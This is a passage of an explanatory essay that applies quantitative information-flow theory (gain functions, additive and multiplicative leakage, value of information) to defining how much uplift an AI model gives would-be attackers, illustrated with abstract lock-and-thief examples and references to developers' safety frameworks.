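# Measuring dangerous capability uplift as decision-relevant information gained by an adversary

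## What uplift evaluations ask and what information-flow theory offers

An uplift evaluation measures *uplift*, which is how much more a person can achieve with an artificial intelligence (AI) model than the same person could achieve without it. The *baseline* is whatever that person has without the model, such as search engines, textbooks, older software, and acquaintances who know the subject. AI developers and government institutes run these evaluations mainly to learn whether access to a model would bring someone with bad intentions closer to, say, a biological weapon or a successful cyberattack.

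The baseline matters because a model's answers alone are a poor guide to the harm they could do. If the maker of a locked box has published its four-digit combination in a manual, a chatbot that outputs the combination adds nothing for anyone willing to look there. But if there is no manual and the box jams for good after ten wrong tries, a chatbot can help someone open it without outputting the combination. Learning that this maker only uses combinations ending in zero cuts the possibilities from 10,000 to 1,000, which raises the chance of success in ten tries from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. A filter that searches the answers for the combination would not block that hint.

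Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security theory, studies a closely related problem. It measures how much an adversary could gain from seeing a program's output when that output reveals something about a secret. Uplift researchers have experiments and policy thresholds but no agreed definition of the quantity they are measuring. Information-flow theory has a precise definition, though theorists developed it for passwords and databases rather than for novices in a laboratory.

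### From biosecurity to the developers' frameworks

The early uplift studies were about biology. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) review them in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, as background to a large study at Amazon (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In one classroom exercise, Soice and colleagues showed that chatbots could give non-scientists dual-use information, which serves both peaceful research and weapons. The exercise had no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether the class would have found the same material with a search engine. RAND, a US policy research organisation, added a comparison by randomly assigning teams of mock attackers to plan with the internet alone or with the internet plus a mid-2023 language model. The internal OpenAI and Anthropic assessments that Gupta and colleagues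 cite relied on the judgement of expert testers and had no control groups.

Developers meanwhile began to tie their model release decisions to the results of dangerous-capability tests. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, meaning a protocol for keeping the risks of the most capable models at an acceptable level. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its policy to September 2023, and METR later counted twelve developers with one.

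These policies rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. For chemical and biological weapons, most thresholds now in force compare a model's help with a baseline. A model reaches the "High" level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company thinks the document no longer fits its systems, but OpenAI was still classifying models by it in September.) A model reaches "CBRN uplift level 1" in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) if it gives people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm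 at severe scale". Google defines "additional" in a footnote as relative to a baseline without generative AI, and applies the same footnote to its thresholds for cyberattacks and manipulation.

Anthropic has moved away from the term "uplift". In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, but the two chemical and biological thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) do not use the word. The lower threshold covers models able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" and gives no baseline. The adjoining recommendation does make a comparison, saying that a developer should argue that users will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". The upper threshold covers models that could substitute for a world-leading specialist whom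 a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote to "otherwise" defines the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Wording thresholds this way makes practical sense because a developer who withholds a model prevents only the harm that would not have happened anyway. OpenAI applies this reasoning when it chooses which risks to track. One of its criteria is that the harm be "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not cause it with existing tools at the same scale and cost. A model that only makes an old attack cheaper can therefore still meet this criterion.

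The baselines differ, but all of them are set in the past, so a 2026 model can cross a threshold even when a rival product offered the same help a year earlier. This has some merit, because if each model were compared only with its immediate predecessor, many small increments could add up to a large danger without any single release looking bad. Google may consider what other public models already offer at a later stage, when it judges whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis and requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when a decision depends heavily on it. Gupta and colleagues instead compare the model directly with other publicly available research and tools.

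Some thresholds don't compare what an attacker could do with and without the model. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Its reason was that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding doesn't measure how much Astra would help an attacker, though many people would guess that a capability this strong would help a lot.

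"Uplift" also means different things to different organizations. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND counts any improvement in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) means help to bad actors with harmful tasks. According to the same paper, OpenAI seldom used the word and applied it to improvements from one model version to the next, but this is based on a 2024 document and is out of date. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI was warning of "novice uplift", meaning help for people with limited scientific knowledge.

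### What a trial compares

The standard uplift trial is designed like a drug trial. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about and randomly assign them to groups, or *arms*. The control arm attempts a task with only the baseline tools, and the treatment arm attempts the same task with those tools and the model. Because assignment is random, a difference in results too large to be luck is probably due to the model rather than to talent or motivation. *Principles and Guidelines* warns, however, that control participants may secretly use a chatbot, which shrinks the measured difference, and that developers may update the model partway through the study.

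Gupta and colleagues asked participants in three groups to write plans for invented scenarios. One group worked with a search engine and no model. Another had the model from the start. The third wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. The researchers call the benefit of starting with the model *generative* uplift, and the improvement between the third group's two versions *revisionist* uplift. The evidence for revisionist uplift is weaker because no group spent a second day revising without the model, so the design cannot separate the model's contribution from the improvement that most plans would get from another day's work.

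The result of an uplift study depends on who takes part as well as on how they are divided. A *novice* in this literature has some technical education but no specialist training, while an *expert* has worked or trained in the field itself. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* treats help to each as a separate danger, since people with minimal expertise might recreate a biological threat and highly skilled actors might create weapons. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists the same two concerns as "novice uplift" and "expert enhancement". An explanation of basic technique may help a novice a great deal and an expert not at all, while the reverse may be true of a subtle data analysis. A model's uplift figure therefore applies only to a given kind of person with a given baseline.

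Even "novice" has no fixed meaning. For the biology part of Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues required at least one completed college-level course in the life sciences and excluded anyone with a degree in the field. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate STEM degree. A biology graduate would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but be too qualified for Amazon's trial.

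A *benchmark* tests the model alone on a fixed set of questions or tasks, whereas an uplift study compares people who had the model with people who did not. Benchmarks supply much of the evidence that accompanies new releases. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical tests, including some on laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes an exploratory test of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since November 2026, that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself. An outside assessment, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026), found the model "highly capable" across SecureBio's biology benchmarks, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

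None of these scores measures uplift, and converting them into a measure of uplift is difficult. A model can answer every question correctly and provide no uplift if the control arm would have found the answers without it. It can also fail most of the questions and still supply the one hint a person was missing, as in the box example. Tests of what a model can do by itself are somewhat more informative, since a person who can get the model to cooperate can achieve at least as much as the model does alone. But they only provide information about the treatment arm, so measuring uplift still requires a control arm.

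Benchmarks dominate anyway because they are cheap and quick to repeat. OpenAI writes in its framework that more frequent releases call for evaluations that scale, with occasional deeper studies to validate them. A human trial needs recruits, graders and weeks of work, and it usually yields a difference in grades. Gupta and colleagues had their graders mark the accuracy and completeness of each step on eleven-point scales and estimate its probability of success. If the treatment arm scored one point higher on accuracy, the grades alone would not show whether that difference would lead anyone to attempt an attack they would not otherwise have attempted.

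### How much a leak is worth

Quantitative information flow starts from the observation that some leakage is unavoidable. When a password checker rejects a guess, it reveals that the password is something else. This leak is tiny, but a checker that revealed nothing could not check passwords. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives two more examples. A statistical database has to reveal something derived from its confidential entries, and it is hard to stop a program's running time or power consumption from depending on the secrets it handles. Because a ban on all leakage would rule out nearly every useful system, researchers instead measure how much a given leak is worth to an adversary.

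Privacy researchers had already tried the absolute rule, in a counterfactual form similar to the one in the AI frameworks. Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a database that they could not have learned without it. Dwork then showed that no useful database meets this standard, because there is always some prior knowledge that an adversary could combine with the database's answers to learn more. A demand that an AI model add nothing to anyone's abilities would very likely fail in a similar way, because a model that can teach chemistry students can also teach those with bad intentions.

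The value of a leak depends on what the adversary wants. One well-known measure is based only on the chance of guessing the whole secret in a single try. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, replaced that fixed goal with a *gain function*, which gives the adversary's payoff from each possible action for each possible value of the secret. In an example from their later paper, a system stores the passwords of 1,000 users, each password one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities, and a program reveals the password of one user picked at random. The same output leaves an adversary who needs the complete list with almost no chance of guessing it, but takes one who needs any single account from a chance of about one in a thousand to certainty.

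The 2014 paper also allows payoffs in money. The increase in the adversary's best expected payoff is then the expected profit from seeing the output, which the adversary can compare with the cost of obtaining that output.

The same approach can score an AI model. The model's *payoff uplift* is the change in the best expected payoff an adversary can secure when the model is added to the baseline. A *secret* here is any unknown fact on which the adversary's best action depends, even if nobody is keeping it confidential. For example, a combination in a published manual is a secret to a person who has not read the manual. Google's phrase "additional expected harm" is close to payoff uplift because it also refers to a change in an expected value, but Google counts harm to the public rather than the attacker's payoff.

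If the box with no manual holds 1,000 coins and getting to it costs 5, a thief without the chatbot wins 1 coin on average from ten tries, so the thief does best to stay at home and ends up with nothing. With the hint about the final zero, ten tries win 10 coins on average, so the trip is worth making and the payoff uplift is 5 coins. If getting to the box costs 20 coins, the thief stays at home with or without the hint. The payoff uplift is then zero, even though the hint still raises the chance of opening the box in ten tries tenfold.

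The calculation needs two inputs. One is the gain function, which here consists of the coins in the box and the cost of the trip. The other is the *prior*, the probabilities that the adversary assigns to the possible values of the secret before consulting the model. In the example, the thief's prior made all 10,000 combinations equally likely. A thief who already knew about the final zero would have set out without the chatbot's help, so the same hint would give that thief zero payoff uplift. Testing the model can't supply either input, so evaluators have to get both from what they know about attackers, who are hard to survey.

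## Gain functions and leakage: the mathematics

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Smith introduced gain functions in 2012 and used a ratio to compare the adversary's position before and after a leak. In 2014, with Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan, they developed a version that uses the difference instead. Both versions use the same few definitions, which an example with three possible secrets can illustrate.

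A thief wants to open a locked box whose code is A, B or C. From what the thief knows about the owner, A has probability 0.5, B has 0.3 and C has 0.2. An adviser, who could be a person or a program, names one code. Whichever code is true, the adviser names it with probability 0.7 and each wrong code with probability 0.15. How much is this advice worth to the thief?

### From prior to posterior

The prior π gives each possible value x of the secret a probability π(x). *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) says that a prior can describe the procedure that produced the secret, such as how often people choose each password. It can also describe what the adversary knows about the target's population, for example that a young person is likely to be at a popular bar on a Saturday night.

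The *channel*, written C, is a table with a row for each value of the secret and a column for each output. The entry C(x, y) is the probability of output y when the secret is x, so every row adds up to 1. In the box example, each row contains 0.7 once and 0.15 twice. If the secret fully determined the output, each row would contain one 1 and zeros elsewhere.

Multiplying each row of the channel by the prior probability of that code gives the probability of every combination of true code and advice:

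| True code | Prior | Adviser names A | Adviser names B | Adviser names C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.210 | 0.045 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.140 |
| Total | 1 | 0.425 | 0.315 | 0.260 |

The bottom row shows how often the adviser names each code. By Bayes' rule, dividing a column by its total gives the *posterior*, the probability of each code after the thief hears that advice. If the adviser names A, the probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.350/0.425, or about 0.82. Naming B raises the probability of B to about 0.67, and naming C raises the probability of C to about 0.54. The adviser is equally reliable for all three codes, but the thief is most confident after hearing A because A was the most likely to begin with.

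The theory assumes that the adversary knows both the prior and the channel. In this example, knowing the channel means knowing how often the adviser is right. A thief who overestimates the adviser's accuracy can do worse with the advice than without it.

### Gains, vulnerability and leakage

In the formulas below, g(w, x) is the adversary's gain from action w when the secret is x. An action can be something other than a single guess at the secret, such as leaving the box alone or trying two codes in a row.

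The *prior g-vulnerability* is the best expected gain the adversary can get without seeing any output:

V(π) = max_w Σ_x π(x) g(w, x)

The sign Σ_x means "add up over all values of x". For each action, the adversary multiplies the gain under each value of the secret by that value's probability and adds up the results. The adversary then picks the action with the highest total.

The *posterior g-vulnerability* is the best expected gain when the adversary sees the output before acting:

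V(π, C) = Σ_y max_w Σ_x π(x) C(x, y) g(w, x)

The only real change is that the maximum is now inside a sum over outputs, because the adversary can choose a different action for each output. *Additive leakage* is the difference V(π, C) − V(π), and *multiplicative leakage* is the ratio V(π, C) / V(π). The 2012 paper took the logarithm of the ratio, which expresses it in bits without changing how channels rank.

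Suppose first that the thief gets one try, gains 1 by entering the right code and loses nothing by entering a wrong one. Without advice, the thief does best to enter A, so the prior vulnerability is 0.50. With advice, the thief does best to enter the code the adviser names, which succeeds with probability 0.350 + 0.210 + 0.140 = 0.70. The additive leakage is 0.20 and the multiplicative leakage is 1.4, or about 0.49 bits.

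### When a wrong guess is costly

Now suppose that a wrong code sets off an alarm, giving the thief a gain of −3, and that the thief can also walk away with a gain of 0. Entering a code that has probability p of being right yields p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. Without advice, every code's probability is well below 0.75, so the thief walks away and the vulnerability is 0. With advice, the thief enters A when the adviser names A, since A is then right with probability 0.82, and walks away otherwise. In the joint table, the adviser names A and is right with probability 0.350 and wrong with probability 0.075, so the expected gain is 0.350 − 3 × 0.075 = 0.125. The additive leakage is therefore 0.125, and the multiplicative leakage is undefined because it is 0.125 divided by 0.

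If the penalty for setting off the alarm is 9, the thief needs to be more than 90% sure of a code before entering it. No advice from this adviser makes the thief that sure, so the thief always walks away and the advice is worth nothing. The advice has not changed, and the thief still learns a good deal about the code from it.

The value of the advice doesn't simply fall as the penalty rises:

| Penalty for a wrong code | Vulnerability without advice | Vulnerability with advice | Difference | Ratio |
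|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | undefined |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | undefined |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The advice is worth most when the penalty is 1. A thief without advice then expects to break even by entering A, so is indifferent between trying and walking away. At lower penalties, the thief would have tried anyway and often succeeded. At higher penalties, less and less of the advice persuades the thief to act, and above about 4.7 none of it does. So advice helps an adversary most when they are close to undecided, and less when they are fully determined or thoroughly deterred.

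The result also depends on whether the action set includes walking away. A thief who has to enter some code despite a penalty of 3 has an expected payoff of −1 without advice and −0.2 with it, so the advice is worth 0.8, more than six times the 0.125 it is worth to a thief who can leave. An evaluator who forgets that most people can decline to attempt an attack could therefore overstate what a piece of help is worth to them.

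### Why the difference and the ratio diverge

For a single adversary with a fixed prior and gain function, both kinds of leakage rank channels in the same order. Américo, Alvim and McIver (2018) explain why in *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow*. The prior vulnerability is the same for every channel, so the channel with the highest posterior vulnerability has both the largest difference and the largest ratio. The two kinds of leakage can disagree when comparing different adversaries, goals or starting points. In the table above, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the difference by about a quarter but nearly quadruples the ratio, mostly because the thief's expected gain without advice gets close to zero.

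Alvim and colleagues (2014) give a much more extreme case. If a leak raises an adversary's chance of success from 2^−1000 to 2^−700, the ratio is 2^300, a number with 91 digits. But the difference is less than 2^−700, so the adversary still has practically no chance.

The same paper also has an example where the difference seems misleading. A rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 and a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 both add 0.3, but the paper calls the first "far more significant". It suggests, roughly, that a leak is significant only when both the difference and the ratio are large. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for noticing that an impossible attack has become possible, but it is harder to defend as a measure of what the leak is worth to the adversary. If success is worth 1 and an attempt costs nothing, both leaks are worth 0.3. If an attempt costs 0.1 and the adversary can decline to make it, the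 first leak raises the adversary's expected payoff from 0 to 0.2 and the second raises it from 0.3 to 0.6, so the leak that the paper calls less significant is worth more.

Ratios also require a meaningful zero. The 2014 paper proves that multiplying every gain by the same positive number leaves the ratio unchanged, and that adding the same number to every gain leaves the difference unchanged. Suppose a patron pays the thief 0.1 for showing up, regardless of the outcome. With a penalty of 3, the vulnerability rises from 0.1 to 0.225, a ratio of 2.25. If the patron pays 1, it rises from 1 to 1.125, a ratio of 1.125. The advice adds 0.125 in both cases, and the payment doesn't change any decision. In standard expected utility theory the zero point is arbitrary, so a ratio of utilities has no fixed meaning. The 2019 paper by Alvim and colleagues avoids the problem by admitting only gain functions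 whose vulnerabilities are never negative, since a ratio between a positive and a negative number would make no sense.

The difference has units, so a value of 0.125 means little until we know whether the unit is a coin or a million coins. But the units also make the difference useful for describing an attacker's decision. As Alvim and colleagues pointed out, an attacker whose gains are in money can weigh the difference directly against the cost of the attack. With a penalty of 3, the thief should hire the adviser for a fee of 0.1 but not for 0.15, a decision the thief could not make from a ratio.

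### Other goals

*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) describes a family of gain functions in which each action is a set of possible secrets, and the adversary gains 1 if the set contains the true secret. Allowing any set with up to k members models an adversary with k tries. With two tries and no penalty, the thief opens the box with probability 0.8 by entering A and then B. The advice raises this to 0.895, because the thief can try the two most likely codes given what the adviser named. With three tries the thief always succeeds, so the advice adds nothing.

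The same family covers partial guesses. Suppose A is an odd number, B and C are even, and the thief only needs to know whether the code is odd. The thief then guesses either {A} or {B, C}. Advice raises the chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.775. This is a larger improvement than for a thief who needs the exact code, partly because confusing B with C no longer matters.

Some goals call for negative gains. Suppose the thief can keep trying codes until the box opens and only cares how long that takes. An action is then an order in which to try the codes, and the gain is minus the number of tries. The best order takes an average of 1.7 tries without advice and about 1.4 with it. In the 2014 paper, Alvim and colleagues use this construction to show that leakage measured by *guessing entropy*, an older measure based on the expected number of guesses, is a special case of additive leakage.

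### Shannon's measure as a special case

*Mutual information*, the usual measure of how much one variable reveals about another, goes back to Claude Shannon's work on communication in 1948. It is the average reduction in *entropy*, where entropy is a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(π) = −Σ_x π(x) log₂ π(x)

Mutual information has no explicit adversary and no payoffs, but the 2014 paper shows that it is additive leakage for one particular gain function. For this function, the adversary must publish a forecast ω that gives a probability to every possible secret, instead of opening anything. If the true secret is x, the gain is log₂ ω(x). The gain is zero if the forecast gave x a probability of 1, and it becomes more negative as that probability falls.

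The expected gain is highest when the forecast ω equals π. Choosing another forecast changes the expected gain by Σ_x π(x) log₂(ω(x)/π(x)). Since the natural logarithm of any positive number t is at most t − 1, this sum is at most a positive constant times Σ_x (ω(x) − π(x)), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. This result is known as Gibbs' inequality. Forecasting π gives an expected gain of −H(π), so the vulnerability is minus the entropy, and the additive leakage is the reduction in entropy.

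In the box example, the advice lowers the entropy from about 1.485 bits to 1.112, so it carries about 0.374 bits of mutual information. That amount is the same whether the alarm penalty is 3 or 9, but the thief gains 0.125 from the advice in one case and nothing in the other. The logarithmic gain function describes someone who is paid for good forecasts, which a thief usually isn't. It is also mathematically odd because, according to the 2014 paper, it needs infinitely many actions and unbounded losses. A forecaster who gave the truth a probability of zero loses an infinite amount.

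Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026), in *A Generalized Leakage Interpretation of Alpha-Mutual Information*, derive Shannon's measure in a different way, by including the adversary's attitude to risk. They score a forecast by the probability it gave to the truth, without the logarithm, but replace the ordinary average with other averages that penalize low scores more heavily. With the geometric mean, the adversary's score in the box example rises from about 0.36 to 0.46, and the logarithm of the ratio is again 0.374 bits. With the ordinary average, the adversary is risk-neutral, and the result is the 0.49 bits of the one-try thief. These two cases belong to a family of measures with a parameter α, which also includes measures between and beyond them. Kamatsuka and Yoshida show that for one well-known version of the family, a smaller α corresponds to a more risk-averse adversary. Choosing between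 two standard measures of information therefore involves an assumption about what the adversary wants.

### Why seeing more never hurts on average

In every example so far, the value of the advice was positive or zero. This holds for every prior, channel and gain function, provided that the adversary has the right prior, understands the channel and picks the best action.

The proof is short. Let w* be the best action without any output. After seeing an output, the adversary can still take w*, and if the adversary does so after every output, the expected gain is exactly what it was before, because the output then has no effect on anything. Choosing the best action for each output separately must do at least as well as that. In symbols:

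Σ_y max_w Σ_x π(x) C(x, y) g(w, x) ≥ max_w Σ_y Σ_x π(x) C(x, y) g(w, x) = V(π)

The last step works because each row of the channel adds up to 1. The argument doesn't require the gains to be positive, and the 2014 paper notes that the result still holds when some are negative.

The argument also shows that the additive leakage is zero if one action is a best choice after every possible output. The adversary then loses nothing by taking that action every time, so the two sides are equal. For example, the thief facing a penalty of 9 walks away after all three answers. Otherwise the leakage is positive, because at least one output would lead the adversary to act differently and do better.

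Alvim and colleagues (2014) give a medical example of the same effect. A test comes out positive for 90% of people with cancer and 7% of people without it, and 1 person in 125 has cancer. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9%. But someone who only wants to guess the diagnosis correctly should guess "no cancer" whatever the result, so for that person the leakage is zero. If correctly identifying a cancer counts 124 times as much as correctly identifying its absence, the best guess does depend on the result, and the test multiplies the expected gain by 1.83. Most doctors' priorities are closer to this second gain function, which is why people use such tests.

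The result can also be seen geometrically. The expected gain from any one action is a straight-line function of the probabilities. With a penalty of 3, entering A yields 4p − 3, where p is the probability of A, and walking away yields 0. The vulnerability at each point is the height of the highest line, so its graph is *convex*, meaning that it bends only upwards. Advice spreads the adversary's beliefs around the prior. In the box example, the probability of A moves from 0.5 to 0.82, 0.24 or 0.29, and the average of these, weighted by how often each occurs, is still 0.5. On a convex graph, the average height at the spread-out points is at least the height at their average. The two are equal if all the points lie on the same straight piece of the graph, as they do with a penalty of 9.

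The 2019 paper by Alvim and colleagues proves the converse, that any continuous, convex measure of vulnerability is the g-vulnerability of some gain function, though possibly one with infinitely many actions. It also proves that if one averages over outputs, convexity is equivalent to leakage never being negative. So anyone who chooses a continuous measure under which information never hurts the adversary on average is implicitly choosing a gain function.

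A measure with a sharp cut-off falls outside this class. Suppose an analyst scores an adversary as 1 if the chance of guessing the secret is at least two thirds and as 0 otherwise. If the secret is one of two codes, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 1. Suppose the adversary then sees an output that changes the probability of the more likely code to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chance. The adversary now knows more, but the average score has dropped to one half. The drop is an artefact of the cut-off, because the adversary's average chance of guessing right is still 0.7.

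The guarantee applies to the average over outputs, not to each output. Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, discuss a secret that has three possible values with probabilities 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16, and a program that reveals whether it is the first. If the program reveals that it isn't, the adversary's chance of guessing the secret drops from 7/8 to 1/2, which looks like a loss of information even though the program has ruled out a value. Soares and colleagues attribute this apparent loss to using 7/8 as the baseline. That was the chance of success over all possible runs, but in this run the adversary's old guess was bound to fail. Given this output, the adversary's chance rises from zero with the old guess to 1/2 with a new one. Averaged over both outputs, the chance of success rises from 0.875 to about 0.94, as the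 theorem requires.

A cautious defender may care more about the worst output than the average one. Soares and colleagues also define a version of leakage that takes the maximum over outputs. For the one-try thief, this maximum is 0.32, because the chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.82 when the adviser names A. The average is 0.20. The maximum is useful for planning against an adversary who gets lucky, but less useful for predicting whether the adversary would pay for the advice, since nobody can know beforehand which answer the adviser will give.

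### The value of information

The idea of additive leakage predates its use in computer security. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School asked how much a manager should pay for a market survey or a sample from a production line before making a decision. Their answer was the expected payoff of deciding with the survey or sample minus the expected payoff of deciding without it. This is additive leakage with a manager in place of the adversary, and Kamatsuka and Yoshida cite the book as the source of the idea. The proof that free information never lowers expected payoff is older. Janina Hosiasson published the central result in 1931, and the statistician I. J. Good made the proof famous in a 1967 note. Security researchers studied the same difference in expected payoff from the side of a defender who wants it to be small,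 and asked what the defender can say about it without knowing the adversary's prior or goals.

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, gave the concept its usual name in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Howard objected to using Shannon's measure for decisions because it depends only on probabilities and leaves out the stakes. In Howard's main example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest competing bid. The costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest competing bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of about 0.28. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal one of the unknowns. Learning the costs would add about 0.01 to the expected profit, while learning the competing bid would double it.

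No adviser can be worth more than a clairvoyant. In the box example, a thief who learns the code for certain gains 1 whatever the penalty. With no penalty, the thief could already expect 0.5, so certainty is worth 0.5 and the adviser supplies two fifths of that value. With a penalty of 3 or 9, certainty is worth 1, but the adviser supplies an eighth of that value at 3 and none at 9. An unreliable source therefore loses its value much faster than a reliable one as the penalty for mistakes rises.

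The values of two pieces of information don't simply add up. In Howard's example, learning both the costs and the competing bid is worth slightly more than the sum of what each is worth alone. The difference can be much larger. Suppose the thief facing a penalty of 9 can consult two advisers who are each right 70% of the time and err independently. Either one alone is worth nothing, as before. But if both name A, the probability of A rises to nearly 96%, and if both name B, the probability of B rises to just over 90%. Acting is then worthwhile in both cases, and the two advisers together are worth about 0.15. Either adviser is therefore worth 0.15 to a thief who already has the other, but nothing to a thief who has neither.

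## Uplift defined as a change in expected payoff

A participant in an uplift trial is much like a thief who already has one adviser and wonders what a second would add. The first adviser corresponds to the baseline and the second to the AI model. Payoff uplift is the change in the thief's expected payoff from adding the second adviser to the first.

### The parts of a trial

A difficult task usually involves a series of choices, such as which method to use, what order to do the steps in and how to set the equipment, and only some combinations work. The secret x is the combination that works. The prior π is what the person believes about x before consulting anything. An action w is either an attempt with one combination or the decision not to try.

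The control arm's search engine, textbooks and acquaintances form a *baseline channel* B, whose output b is whatever the person learns from them. The treatment arm gets b and also the output y of the model's channel C. Payoff uplift is the difference between the best expected gains in these two situations:

U = V(π, (B, C)) − V(π, B)

In the first term, the adversary chooses an action for each pair of outputs:

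V(π, (B, C)) = Σ_b Σ_y max_w Σ_x π(x) P(b, y | x) g(w, x)

Here P(b, y | x) is the probability of getting b from the baseline and y from the model when the secret is x. U is the model's average additive leakage to a person who has already learned everything they can from the baseline, so it is never negative.

Researchers who study ordinary decisions, such as medical diagnoses, use the same difference in expected payoff. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna et al., 2026) calls it the marginal value of AI information and uses a doctor's own knowledge as the baseline. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) instead uses the person's past decisions, on the reasoning that any information people use should eventually show up in what they decide. An analyst with records of decisions and outcomes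 can then estimate how much better those decisions could have been with the AI's output added.

The baseline always includes some technology. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had worked on uplift studies. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a study of Copilot measures what Copilot adds to autocomplete.

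The analysis so far treats the model as an information channel. It does not capture how an agent that carries out steps itself also changes what a person can do.

### Why the model's own leakage is not enough

Suppose a box has five switches and opens only if each is in the right position, up or down. The thief gets one try, gains 1 if the box opens and loses nothing if it doesn't. The manual gives the positions of switches 1, 2 and 3, so a thief who has it must guess the other two and succeeds with probability 0.25. Four models each reveal some of the positions:

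| Switches the model reveals | Success with the model alone | Success with manual and model | Payoff uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4, 5 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.75 |

On a quiz with one question per switch, the last model would score lowest, with two out of five, although no other model is worth more to this thief. The second and third models would tie, but one is worth three times as much as the other. Amin and colleagues prove that the value an AI adds to a person's knowledge, divided by the AI's value alone, can be zero or any positive number.

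A model can even be worthless alone but decisive when combined with another source. Suppose a box has two buttons, and the owner tossed two coins to decide which one opens it. The left button opens the box if the coins match, and the right button opens it if they differ (an *exclusive-or* of two random bits). The manual records the first toss, and a chatbot can reveal the second. A thief with only one of these sources picks the correct button with probability 0.5, because the unknown coin is equally likely to match or differ. A thief with both always picks correctly. The chatbot's leakage alone is therefore zero, but its payoff uplift for a thief who has the manual is 0.5.

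Testing each source separately would miss this. Whichever button is right, the chatbot is equally likely to say heads or tails, so its channel has the same table as a chatbot that answers at random. The two differ only in the joint probabilities P(b, y | x). Measuring that difference requires giving the treatment arm the baseline tools as well as the model.

Kawamoto and colleagues use an exclusive-or example to show the limits of their results on combining channels. They prove that if the prior is uniform, the adversary gets one guess, and the two sources err independently, the pair cannot leak more bits than the sum of what each leaks alone, so two sources that are worthless separately are also worthless together. This result does not apply to the coins because, once the right button is fixed, each coin determines the other.

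Independent sources can also complement each other when the prior is lopsided. In another of Kawamoto and colleagues' examples, one of two possible values has probability 0.9, and each source is right 90% of the time. One source leaves the chance of guessing correctly at 0.9, because even a report of the unlikely value only makes the two values equally likely. Two sources raise it to 0.972. Amin and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine, where a disease is so rare that neither the doctor's assessment nor the AI's can alone make the diagnosis certain enough to start treatment, but the two together can.

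Whether two sources complement each other also depends on the goal. Suppose someone wins a bet by correctly naming either of the owner's coins. The manual guarantees a win, so the chatbot adds nothing for this person, although it is worth 0.5 to the thief. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) makes the same point with the share prices of two technology companies, which may be substitutes for a trader considering a fund that tracks the whole sector. An earlier definition counted two signals as substitutes only if they were substitutes in every decision. The paper objects that most pairs are substitutes for some decisions and complements for others.

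### What a difference in scores estimates

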